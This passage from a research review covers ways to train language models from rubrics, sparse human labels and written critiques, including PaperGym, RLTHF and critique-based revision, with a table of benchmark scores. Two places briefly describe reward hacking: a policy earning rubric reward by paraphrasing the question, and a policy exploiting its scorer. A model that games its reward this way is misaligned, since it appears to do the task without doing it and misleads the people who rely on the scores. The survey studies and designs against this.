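Extracting criteria from papers avoids that work, but *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the question and the criteria come from the same part of a paper, a plan can earn reward by paraphrasing the question. In an example from Goel and colleagues, the first half of the criteria check requirements already stated in the goal. *PaperGym* takes the question from a paper's aims and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments. This lowers the share of criteria that the question reveals to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets.

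### Spreading a few human labels further

Other projects use a small number of human labels to improve a large number of automatic ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* finds human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and shows them to several language models as examples before the models vote on a label. Ye and Benton got poor results from examples in the prompt, but they usually used the same few for every story, and their policy could exploit the scorer directly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the examples change with each pair, and the language models label a fixed set of answers.

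*RLTHF* sends people the pairs that the AI probably labelled wrongly. This can help less when the AI labels are already good. For summaries, a policy trained only on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 60.2% for one trained on human labels, so there was little left to gain. The gap was larger for dialogue, where the win rates were 49.2% and 55.7%.

Ye and Benton tried choosing as examples the answers on which the weak scorer was least consistent or disagreed most with the expert, but neither method produced better revised prompts than random selection. However, those prompts could use only five or ten examples, while *RLTHF* selected thousands of labels for training.

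### Giving the criticism to the policy

In all these methods, feedback reaches the policy as a number or a preference. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the policy read the criticism itself. The policy writes a first draft, a larger model criticises it, and the policy revises. Training then makes the revised version more likely as a response to the original prompt, so that the model learns to write it without help. The strength of the update depends on

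advantage = score of the revision − average score of the first drafts.

If the drafts average 5 out of 10 and every revision scores 8, each revision has an advantage of 3. GRPO would compare the revisions only with one another, so each would have an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from a critique that had helped every time.

A second method trains the policy to predict the critique of its draft. The table compares both methods with training on scores alone. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and language models gave all the scores, from 1 to 10. WritingBench includes many kinds of writing besides stories.

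| Training | LitBench stories | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| Scores only | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| Scores only, with criticism and revision | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Learning from revised drafts | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Predicting the critique | 8.40 | 6.39 |

The third row shows that letting the policy revise during training isn't enough, since it mainly learns to respond to criticism that it won't have later. The much smaller gains on WritingBench suggest that part of the improvement was specific to the training task or its judge. On mathematics and a logic puzzle, replacing the critique with a statement that the draft was correct or incorrect generally worsened the results. Song and colleagues did not report this test for stories.

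Criticism can also show the training algorithm where an answer went wrong. GRPO assigns a single advantage to each answer, so one bad paragraph counts against the good ones. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small web applications and had the grader trace each failure to the code that probably caused it. If an application scored below its group's average, the update counts the tokens in the faulty code three times as heavily as the rest. In a good application, the faulty code gets slightly less credit than the other code. This would be harder for a story, where the cause of a weak ending may be spread over several pages.

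Some methods use no numerical reward. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write answers that fit given feedback, so that a user can later ask for an answer that would earn praise. On summaries, this matched PPO with 20% of the samples. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds further rounds in which the model tries to write answers that deserve positive feedback and then receives new criticism of them.

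Song and colleagues' method needs a critique of nearly every draft in training, which a language model can supply but human experts can't. Ye and Benton's scorer needs far fewer because it applies what it learns from one critique to other answers. The two approaches could be combined by training a scorer on a few thousand human critiques and having it write the rest for the policy to read. In *PaperGym*, Wang and colleagues already use each rubric twice, first as extra information for a copy of the policy that acts as its teacher, and then as the reward.
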